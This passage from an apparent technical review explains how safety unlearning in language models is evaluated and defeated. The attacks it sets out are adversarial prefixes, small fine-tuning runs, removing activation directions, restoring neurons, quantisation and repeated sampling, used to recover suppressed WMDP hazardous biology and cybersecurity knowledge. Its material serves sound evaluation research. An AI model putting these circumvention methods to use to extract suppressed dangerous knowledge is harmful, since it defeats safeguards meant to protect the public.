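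The other 1,267 questions were not used in the search, so the prefix couldn't contain their answers. However, the highest-scoring prefixes did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other prefixes did, but the model's replies were then often wrong and overconfident. The 53.9% score on answer letters therefore exaggerates what somebody could learn by chatting with the model.

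The same reasoning would lead to a different attack on ECO, which scrambles a question's embeddings when a separate classifier flags the question. Łucki and colleagues left ECO out of their tests because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. They suggested that an attacker concentrate on fooling the classifier, for example by splitting the words into single characters, but they didn't try this.

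### A few examples of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning if the method made only a shallow change that almost any further training disturbs. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 5 to 1,000 examples. They used the forget set, the retain set and Wikipedia text to compare data close to the hazardous knowledge with data far from it.

Ten examples from the retain set brought the RMU model to 61.6% accuracy, recovering about 92% of what it had lost. MMLU scores fell by less than two points for every model. With 1,000 retain-set examples, the NPO and DPO models also recovered fully.

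Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples "unrelated", though WMDP's retain set for biology consists of biology papers screened to exclude hazardous material. For the NPO and DPO models, they also turned the papers into multiple-choice questions with the right answers attached, so part of the gain may come from the models no longer refusing questions in that format. This doesn't apply to the RMU model's 61.6%, because they trained that model on plain text. It is harder to say what recovery by fine-tuning proves in general, because fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already had.

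### Why NPO held up better

The best attack on NPO reached 52.7%, which recovered about two thirds of what the model had lost in unlearning, while RMU's protection was removed completely. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign that NPO unlearns more deeply.

Other explanations are possible. The NPO model's MMLU score was six points below the original's before any attack, so some of the missing biology may be general damage, which undoing the suppression would not repair. Also, none of the five attacks was fitted to NPO as closely as two of them were to RMU. Łucki and colleagues designed enhanced GCG around RMU's noise, and removing a direction is the natural way to undo a loss that pushes activations along one.

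Against an attacker who has the weights, RMU protected the knowledge less well than ordinary refusal training with DPO, which unlearning was supposed to improve on. Łucki and colleagues recovered a higher score from RMU with every attack except reading the intermediate layers, where the DPO model leaked more.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for black-box access, so Łucki and colleagues were testing it beyond its stated purpose. Their results are relevant to whether RMU removes knowledge and whether a developer can safely release the weights. They also used WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but unlearning had lowered scores on these much less, so the results were erratic.

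### If the attacker doesn't have the original model

Direction removal, as described so far, needs the original model to compute the average difference, and an attacker who has that model can get the knowledge from it directly. This requirement hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the knowledge is still in the unlearned weights, but it is a serious limitation for a developer who releases only the unlearned version and wants to know what outsiders could do with it.

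Łucki and colleagues point out that an attacker could make a substitute for the original model by fine-tuning away the unlearning. That is a weak reply, because the fine-tuned model would already answer the questions.

Łucki and colleagues' better reply is a variant that uses only the unlearned model. The attacker collects its activations on hazardous questions and on harmless text, then takes the difference between the two averages. For the harmless text, they used Wikipedia articles and MMLU questions in the same four-option format. This direction also includes the ordinary difference between dangerous biology and other subjects, so it shows less exactly what unlearning changed. Before averaging, the attacker has to discard a few tokens with extreme activations, such as Zephyr's start-of-text marker, because they would distort the averages. They report that direction removal works without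 the original model, but less well.

Reading intermediate layers, pruning and fine-tuning don't need the original either. Of the five attacks, they list only enhanced GCG as requiring it.

### LUNAR

A 2026 red-teaming project shows more clearly how much the original model helps an attacker. It targeted LUNAR, which its developers had presented as robust to several white-box attacks, including the logit lens and an attempt to reverse the direction LUNAR relies on.

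LUNAR retrains a single matrix in one layer. On forget-set questions, the new matrix moves the activations into a region where the model normally says it doesn't know. Because the change is so narrow, LUNAR damages the model's other abilities less than gradient ascent or NPO does, but an attacker also has only one change to undo.

The researcher worked with Llama 2 7B after LUNAR had unlearned part of PISTOL, a benchmark of invented legal contracts. With both the old and new weights, the researcher subtracted one matrix from the other and found that the difference was close to rank one. It could be written approximately as

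$$\Delta W \approx \sigma\, u v^{\top}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors and $\sigma$ is a number. A change of this form can shift the layer's output only along $u$. Removing that direction brought back every forgotten answer. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because an attacker with both models could have copied the old matrix back.

The researcher then looked for the direction without using the original model or the knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. At each of the model's 32 layers, the attack compared the average activation on forget-set questions that the model declined with the average on other questions that it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had edited. The direction of that difference was almost the same as the one computed from the weights (cosine similarity 0.988).

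Removing half of the component along this direction recovered 45% of the answers, up from about 5% before the attack. Removing more made the model produce garbage, and removing less produced fluent but wrong answers. An attacker without an answer key would notice the garbage but might have trouble telling the correct answers from the fluent mistakes. In this case, having the original model allowed the researcher to recover all of the answers instead of 45%.

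In another attack, the researcher used a training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to find a way around the edited layer. GRPO has the model write several replies to each question, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better replies more likely. The researcher scored replies by their word overlap with the right answer. After five passes, the model answered 60% of questions correctly on the first try, up from 5%. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited one, so the training seems to have altered the activations early enough that they no longer triggered LUNAR's redirection.

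Like REBEL, this attack has the weakness that its score depends on the right answer, although GRPO never shows the model that answer. Rewarding lucky guesses during training can teach the model a fact it didn't know. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since the unlearned model already produced the right answer within 16 tries on about 30% of the questions. A control on a model that had never seen the contracts would have shown how much of the gain came from lucky guesses.

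The project tested only one model, on one synthetic benchmark, with one edited layer. LUNAR can also edit several layers, which might be harder to undo. Even so, the earlier claim of robustness was based on attacks that didn't make full use of how the method works.

### Is the knowledge hidden behind a refusal?

Attacks on refusal training inspired direction removal. Earlier research found that a single direction in the activations controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request, and that removing it makes the model comply. If unlearning works by making the model refuse, removing this direction should bring the knowledge back.

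Another small study tested this idea in 2026 on six public versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP's biology material with a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO, gradient difference, IDK-AP, RMU with ILU, and NPO with ILU. IDK-AP trains a model to say "I don't know" while preserving its other answers, and ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

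The researcher first checked whether removing the supposed refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests that weren't used to find it. If the direction doesn't control refusal, a failure to recover knowledge by removing it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Only one of the six models passed the check. For RMU with ILU, removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't rise. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, refusal and unlearning appear to be separate mechanisms.

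The hypothesis was hard to test on the other models. With plain RMU, removing the direction only partly reduced refusals. The IDK-AP model had stopped refusing harmful requests before the researcher intervened, although the original Llama refused 98% of them. The two NPO models and the one unlearned with gradient difference wrote such incoherent text that their refusal rates meant little.

The researcher then removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models on forget-set text, as Arditi and Chughtai had done. In a further test, the researcher fine-tuned each unlearned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to biology. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

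| Method | Biology: before | Biology: direction removed | Biology: after maths training | MMLU: before maths training | MMLU: after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed gain | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
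| Gradient difference | 26.4 | no confirmed gain | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

Removing random directions had no such effect, so the gains in the third column don't come from disturbing the activations in general. An evaluator who tried only the refusal direction on the model unlearned with RMU and ILU would have found no recovery, but removing a direction fitted to what unlearning had changed recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy.

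The maths training is a harder test than training on Łucki and colleagues' biology papers, but the RMU model still returned to within four points of the original. The gradient difference model shows why an evaluator needs to measure general ability as well. Its biology score more than doubled, but so did its MMLU score, which had been at chance. Fine-tuning had probably repaired a model that could no longer handle multiple-choice questions on any subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case. After gradient ascent had ruined a Zephyr model, relearning raised its accuracy on forgotten material by 16.5 points and its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%. The paper treats this as partial repair of a collapsed model rather than recovery of the targeted knowledge.

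Repairing a model can still uncover knowledge that was in its weights all along. But the score can't show whether gradient difference had hidden the biology knowledge in particular or made all of the model's knowledge inaccessible.

Choosing the correct letter is also weak evidence that the model understands the answer. The researcher looked at what two of the models wrote on questions they got right only after the intervention. With RMU, the explanation supported the chosen option in 40% of cases, contradicted it or made no sense in 37%, and gave it no support in 23%. With RMU and ILU, it supported the chosen option in 47%.

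For comparison, on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only about 60% of the explanations supported the answer. About a third contradicted it or were incoherent, versus about 7% for the original Llama. Much of the confused reasoning therefore comes from damage that unlearning did and the attack didn't repair. In the most extreme case, direction removal more than doubled the NPO model's letter score, but the model still couldn't write a coherent sentence. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from small samples.

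### Restoring single neurons

Directions describe the combined effect of many parts of the network. Shone and Dunlap looked for the individual parts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and studied publicly available models that others had trained to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material.

They analyzed the model neuron by neuron. Each neuron in a given layer responds to some pattern in the text and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of its response. They could therefore compare each neuron before and after unlearning to see which ones changed, and on what kind of text.

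They also scored the answers differently. Instead of asking for a letter, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of the four options. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. On the usual letter test, the unlearned models' scores had fallen towards chance.

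Shone and Dunlap found that the methods lowered the letter scores in two main ways. The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. Infobae reports that certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before unlearning, but stayed weak on other text. The neurons' output added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Arditi and Chughtai had given a similar account of RMU two years earlier.

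Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, worked differently. The models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage affected all kinds of text. This could explain why Łucki and colleagues recovered 38.6% from NPO and only 31.8% from RMU by reading the intermediate layers, since NPO may let the answer form while RMU prevents it. But the NPO figure is still far below the original model's, so late suppression can't be the only effect in that model.

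In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap recovered part of the suppressed knowledge by returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, as Inc. Russia also reports. A model of the size they tested has about 460,000 neurons. After the change, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons, the appropriate control, did almost nothing.

An attacker can also remove a direction from the model's activations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports the results for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted these models' activations in a common direction. With that direction removed, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of the questions, compared with 32–47% before.

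Restoring a neuron requires the original weights, so this attack is again better suited to an audit than to theft. The study did not check its count of 14 models against a retrained reference, so some of the right answers may have ranked first because of ordinary computing knowledge. It also did not test whether any of the models could help a person carry out a cyberattack.

The choice of benchmark may have favoured backdoors. WMDP gives developers one collection of texts to unlearn, then asks questions that may depend on facts found elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap suggest that true deletion might do poorly on current tests for this reason, since a model that had lost exactly what those texts taught could still answer many of the questions. A method that makes the model fail whenever the topic comes up would score well. They doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge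 that was missing from those texts, and propose isolating dangerous knowledge during initial training instead. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, but their experiments don't show that removal is impossible.

### Quantisation

Quantising a model can also undo unlearning by accident. This routine form of compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits. At four bits per weight, the weights in each group can take only 16 different values.

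Unlearning often changes individual weights very little, partly because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Compression can erase these small changes by rounding the weights. Suppose, for example, that it rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.02. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.043 to 0.047, both values round to 0.04. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves much like a compressed copy of the original, and it may give answers that the full-precision unlearned model withheld.

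Methods that make larger changes to the weights are less exposed to this, and LUNAR reports that its method withstood quantisation. Anyone releasing weights can easily check for the problem by compressing the unlearned model to the formats people normally use and running the same questions again.

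## What does repeated sampling reveal that greedy decoding hides?

An attacker can also repeat the same prompt without modifying the model. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a second request can produce a different answer. Most unlearning benchmarks remove this randomness by using greedy decoding.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

A language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a raw score $y(v)$. Sampling converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random:

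$$P(v) = \frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{w\in V} e^{y(w)/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even, and a lower one favours the most likely token. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Take the earlier made-up example of Carmen Montenegro, the invented author of historical fiction. After unlearning, the model gave a probability of 0.90 to "I don't know" and 0.06 to the right genre, a ratio of 15 to 1. If each answer were a single token, a temperature of 2 would shrink the ratio to about 4 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 225 to 1. At $T=1$, each reply names the right genre with probability 0.06, and the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replies is

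$$1-(1-0.06)^n$$

which passes 95% at 50 replies. The attacker doesn't need to know the answer in advance, either. Out of 100 replies, about six would name historical fiction and each of the other genres would turn up once or not at all, so the attacker could throw away the refusals and take the most common genre.

Many services also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.8$, "I don't know" would be the only candidate left, so the right genre would never appear, however many replies were sampled. The right genre would remain a candidate with $p=0.95$.

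An evaluator may therefore find no leaks only because the decoding setting rules them out. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measured how much training text a model reproduces under top-k sampling with $k=40$. The share levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 tries, because every other passage contained at least one token ranked below fortieth and the model could never produce it at this setting. The best decoding setting also changed with the number of tries.

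### One unlikely token

Greedy decoding commits to one token at a time, so it can miss a text that is more probable as a whole than the one it returns. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found an example in Pythia 12B, an open model that had not been unlearned. They gave it 50 tokens from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the model chose a different one and diverged from the text. If it had chosen the correct token there, every remaining token would have ranked first. With top-k sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage in 16.2% of tries, so a user would need about six tries on average.

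They also tested 10,000 emails from the training data of the smaller Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them, while sampling could reproduce 9.04% given enough tries. With only a few tries, sampling reproduced fewer emails than greedy decoding. It took about 17 samples per email before 1.3% of the emails had at least a 50% chance of appearing.

Unlearning can leave an answer in the same position, hidden behind a single token. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

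$$p(y\mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Suppose an answer has six tokens and unlearning has cut the probability of the first to 1%, but each of the others still has a 90% chance once the tokens before it are in place. The full answer has a probability of about 0.6%, so sampling 117 times gives an even chance of seeing it at least once. If unlearning had cut all six tokens to 1%, the probability would be one in a trillion.

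In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model that had unlearned BBC news articles. They drew 500 replies to a question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50, and examined those that contained the answer. After the pound sign, the correct first digit had an average probability of 0.18, while later parts of the price had probabilities of 0.64 and 0.86. These averages come from just two replies. Few continuations make sense after "£45.", so some of the increase would also occur in a model that had never read the article. The same measurement on the retrained reference would have been a useful control.

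An evaluator who knows the exact wording of a secret doesn't need to sample. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes how to pass the text through the model once and multiply the token probabilities, which gives the exact probability of a verbatim leak. This works for a phone number or a paragraph of a novel, but when a model could express a fact in thousands of ways, the evaluator has to sample replies and score them.

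### Harry Potter questions, each asked 100 times

Schwinn and colleagues ran an early test of repeated sampling in 2024, as a baseline for their attack with optimised embeddings. They asked the "Who's Harry Potter" model each of their 55 questions 100 times, using top-k sampling with $k=10$.

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered at least once (%) | 7.3 | 12.7 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 9.1 |

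Sampling's best result was close to the 30.9% reached by the strongest embedding attack, which requires the model's weights. Sampling requires only a service that lets the user choose the decoding settings, and the ordinary temperature of 1 already produced most of the effect. At a temperature of 10, the model picks almost evenly among its ten most likely tokens, and its output soon stops making sense.

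A single sampled reply was correct 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 9.7% for embedding attacks that had produced their agreeable opening. If every question had leaked at that rate, 100 tries would have recovered about 97% of the answers. They recovered 27.8%, so the leaks must have come from a minority of the questions, which the model answered correctly about 13% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues chose the temperature on the same questions they reported, which makes the result look slightly better, and they didn't sample a model that had never been trained on the books.

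### Bounds on the leak rate, and what an average misses

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned repeated sampling into a formal evaluation. The evaluator draws $n$ replies to a question, counts the number $c$ that leak, and computes an upper limit on the true leak rate:

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; c+1,\; n-c)$$

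$B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, and the true rate lies below the limit with confidence $1-\alpha$. Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 replies and 99% confidence. If none of the replies leaks, the limit is 0.45%. Even at that leak rate, somebody who asked another 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting the answer.

Scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as word overlap, need a different upper limit on how often a reply scores above some threshold. This limit is the observed share plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$. With the same settings, the added margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the limit can't rule out rare leaks.

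With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything the Harry Potter questions asked about, but the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Scholten and colleagues claim that simple sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned information, which goes well beyond the Harry Potter result. In a test on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small model, they drew 1,024 replies to one question. Pairs of methods with identical greedy scores had very different spreads.

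One combined score accounts for spread by adding twice the standard deviation of the leakage scores to their mean. Suppose every reply from one model has a leakage score of 0.1, while another model reveals everything in 10% of replies and nothing in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.1, but the combined score is 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The combined score is still low when leaks are rare, and it doesn't depend on how many times an attacker can ask. A model that reveals everything once in 1,000 replies scores about 0.06, but an attacker who samples 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of getting the secret at least once.

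An average over questions can hide changes too. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on TOFU for a model unlearned with NPO. Under greedy decoding, 19% of the questions leaked, and under sampling, 20.5% of the replies did. These averages were close because two changes almost cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of replies, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. Since about four fifths of the questions were in the first group, an attacker with many tries gains far more from the first change than he loses from the second.

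### The most revealing of k replies

leak@k puts the number of tries into the measure. It is the expected leakage score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled replies to a question:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

where $S_j$ is the score of reply $j$. If a reply can only leak (1) or not (0), and leaks with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

The evaluator doesn't know $p$. Drawing $k$ replies once and taking the highest score would give an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number of replies, $n$, of which $c$ leak, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ from these $n$ would include a leak. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them avoid every leaking reply, so the estimate is

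$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is correct on average because any $k$ replies picked at random from $n$ independent ones are also independent. The probability that they contain no leak is $(1-p)^k$, which is therefore the average value of the fraction.

With $n=200$ and $c=2$, the estimate at $k=1$ is $1-198/200$, or 1%. At $k=64$ it is

$$1-\frac{136\times135}{200\times199}\approx 0.54$$

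A model that leaks the answer in 1% of its replies would look nearly perfect to someone who asked once, but someone who asked 64 times would get the answer at least once about half the time. Substituting the observed leak rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 47% here, but this estimate is too low on average.

If the scores are graded, the evaluator applies the same formula at each threshold between 0 and 1, counting every reply that reaches the threshold as a leak. The estimate is the average of the results over all thresholds.

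The estimate for a single question is still rough. If one of the 200 replies had leaked instead of two, the estimate at $k=64$ would be 32%, and if three had leaked, it would be 69%. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated a TOFU evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation at $k=128$ was less than 0.007.

If none of the 200 replies leaks, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but the true leak rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the bound that Scholten and colleagues use. At that rate, 128 tries would produce at least one leak about 95% of the time. An evaluator making a claim about one particular secret should therefore report the bound along with the estimate.

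### Results on TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 replies to every question in their three tests. For TOFU, they used a Llama model with about a billion parameters that had to forget 20 authors. A separate classifier judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. Word overlap would have been misleading, since it gives a score of 0.8 to a reply that wrongly says Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy.

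The table shows their results at $T=1$ and $p=1$, where sampling excludes no tokens. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that gives one of the two losses priority instead of adding them. LoUK is another recent method. Scholten and colleagues proposed "NPO with entropy penalty" as a defence that trains the model to vary its answers less on forget-set questions. The last column shows each score minus the retrained reference's score.

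| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | Excess at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.264 |
| Retrained reference | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.213 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.142 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.123 |
| LoUK | not reported | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
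| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| RULE | not reported | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

The entropy penalty did not help in this test. Scholten and colleagues had combined it with a rule that switches to greedy decoding when the model is very confident, but this test used a fixed temperature without that rule. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also omit the rule.

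Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the methods rank in almost the same order whatever the number of samples. But in their results, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO when the evaluator asks once, and more than BLUR-NPO when the evaluator asks 128 times. A developer choosing between the two therefore needs to know how many tries an attacker will get.

Top-p mattered more than temperature. At $T=1$ and $p=0.2$, the TOFU scores hardly rose with the number of samples. At $T=0.2$ and $p=1$, the leaks were clear. One question asked for the name of a fictional author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. With both settings at 0.2, the most revealing of 128 replies from the NPO model gave a wrong name. With $p$ raised to 1, the most revealing reply gave the right one. The formulas suggest that this is because $p=0.2$ removes all other tokens when the leading token has a probability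 above 0.2, so temperature has no effect. A low temperature makes the other tokens less likely, but they can still be sampled.

MUSE-News showed the same pattern, although temperature had more influence there. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 questions with short answers and measured what share of the correct answer's words each reply contained. With a single sample, the average score was 0.23 for NPO and 0.22 for gradient difference. At $k=128$, NPO scored 0.94 and gradient difference 0.93, almost as high as the original model's 0.97, while BLUR-NPO scored 0.79.

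On WMDP's biology questions, they tested two versions of Zephyr-7B. The RMU model's accuracy rose with $k$ and again depended mostly on top-p. But repeated guessing would also raise a multiple-choice score, so the increase is weak evidence of knowledge. A second, more informative test used written answers, which another language model graded for how much they revealed. The RMU model's answers revealed almost nothing when both settings were 0.2, and clearly more over repeated tries when both were 1.

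The NPO model scored 26% on the multiple-choice test for every $k$. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original. Its written answers were mostly gibberish. Repeated sampling revealed no hidden knowledge, but it could hardly do so in a model that can no longer write about the subject.

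### The reference also leaks

The reference model, retrained without data on the 20 forgotten authors, still scores 0.622 on TOFU with 128 samples. It appears to leak more than BLUR-NPO.

Part of this score comes from guessing. A fluent model asked about an author's genre or a parent's profession will give a plausible answer, and in 128 tries it will give many. On the news questions, for example, the retrained model had not been trained on the news that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs or that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes from a Russian weapons manufacturer, but it produced both figures within 128 tries.

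The classifier's mistakes also add to the score. Because leak@k takes the highest score, one wrong approval marks a question as leaked. If the classifier wrongly approved 1% of replies at random, 72% of the questions would count as leaked after 128 tries. The classifier probably also rejects some correct replies. Under greedy decoding, the model before unlearning passes on only 34% of the questions, even though it had trained on the answers. Either this small model learned them badly or the classifier rejects many correct replies.

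Subtracting the reference model's score removes the part that a model without the knowledge would also score, provided the classifier makes similar mistakes on both models. At $k=128$, the remaining excess is 0.264 before unlearning and 0.123 after NPO, so NPO keeps 47% of it. Gradient difference keeps 81%. Under greedy decoding, the corresponding figures are 41% and 82%. So on this benchmark, repeated sampling greatly raises the raw scores but barely changes how much of the original advantage each method seems to leave. Most of NPO's increase from 0.190 to 0.745 would occur even if no knowledge remained.

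The leaks can still be real, because the average includes both questions with easily guessed answers and questions that are nearly impossible to guess. When asked for the author from Tel Aviv, the reference model gave a wrong name even in its most revealing reply, while the NPO model's most revealing reply gave the right one. Such a result is good evidence of suppressed knowledge, and an evaluator can find similar cases by comparing the two models question by question.

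The excess also depends on $k$. If the unlearned model answers a question correctly in 5% of replies and the reference does so in 1%, the excess is 0.04 at $k=1$, 0.53 at $k=32$ and 0.27 at $k=128$. It falls at large $k$ because the reference also becomes likely to give at least one correct reply. An evaluator who reports only one large $k$ could miss a difference that is obvious at a moderate one.

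This problem hardly affects long exact quotations. Hayes and colleagues ran their email test on messages that Pythia 2.8B had never seen. Practically none had at least a 10% chance of appearing word for word until the number of tries passed 50,000. A model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens in a row, so the raw score is close to the excess for copied text, but not for a name, a number or a genre, which are easier to guess.

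### Scores far below the reference

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, Robust Unlearning under LEak@k metric (RULE), and its score of 0.041 is far below what a model without the knowledge would get. RULE starts from a model that another method has unlearned and trains it for three more rounds. Before each round, it samples 20 replies to each forget-set question and expands the forget set with those that the classifier marks as leaks. It also samples replies to questions about the other authors and adds the correct ones to the retain set. That may explain why its score on those authors, 0.397, is higher than the original model's 0.369.

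A model that merely lacked the facts would guess correctly much more often than this score shows, so RULE must have taught the model to avoid the right answers, either by declining to answer or by naming other things. If it names other things, an attacker may be able to identify the right answer by its absence. For example, if a model asked 1,000 times for an author's genre mentions every common genre except historical fiction, an attacker could infer that the author writes historical fiction.

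The low score also depends on the test. RULE trains on TOFU's own questions with the same classifier that later grades the model, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. On MUSE-News, where it trained on newly written questions that did not overlap with the test, it scored 0.68 at $k=128$, which is better than BLUR-NPO's 0.79 but still far from zero. Its score on retained news also fell, from 0.32 to 0.20.

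Partial Model Collapse (PMC), also in the comparison, trains a model repeatedly on its own safest replies, without using the correct answers. It scored 0.149 on TOFU. A model that always gives the same safe reply never guesses correctly by chance, whether or not it still holds the fact, so a score below the reference doesn't show whether the fact was removed or only suppressed. PMC's score on the retained authors dropped to 0.235.

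For hazardous knowledge, a developer may welcome a model that does worse than one that never learned the material, as long as the avoidance survives other attacks. For personal data, the same avoidance creates a new leak. MUSE's PrivLeak score detects one sign of this, an abnormally high loss on the forgotten text. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that stock refusals are another strong sign that a person's data was in the forget set, a problem known as the Streisand effect. If a chatbot discusses every other doctor in a town but refuses in all 128 samples to say anything about one of them, a patient can infer that this doctor probably asked for a deletion.

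## Does recovery by fine-tuning prove that the knowledge was still there?

In a relearning attack, a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small amount of data and checks whether other forgotten knowledge returns. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts. A model that answers correctly afterwards may therefore have recovered an old fact or learned a new one, and its score would be the same either way.

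Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without uncovering hidden knowledge. The training data may contain the answers, or clues from which the model can work them out. The model may also learn how to handle the test, for example by replying with a single letter. Or training may repair general damage that unlearning did to the model. Łucki and colleagues used ten examples, too few to contain the answers to over a thousand test questions, but the other explanations are harder to rule out.

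### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin by defining removal. Suppose a model has learnt that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards don't depend on which year was true. In symbols,

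$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as which of two neighbouring years is right.

Nobody can compute this quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack they call Retraining on T. They divide the forget set at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing all of $T$ doesn't help anyone guess $V$. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers, fine-tuning on $T$ should weaken that behavior, and the answers to $V$ should return as well.

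Since $T$ doesn't reveal $V$, the attacker can train on hundreds of facts instead of a few. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. Three of their datasets cover facts a model learns in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions grouped by subject, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, which kept 785 of 3,260 questions. A fourth assigns random birth years to invented people.

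They unlearned each dataset from Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They measured the result as

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

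The original model gets the same retraining, so practice at multiple-choice questions should help both models.

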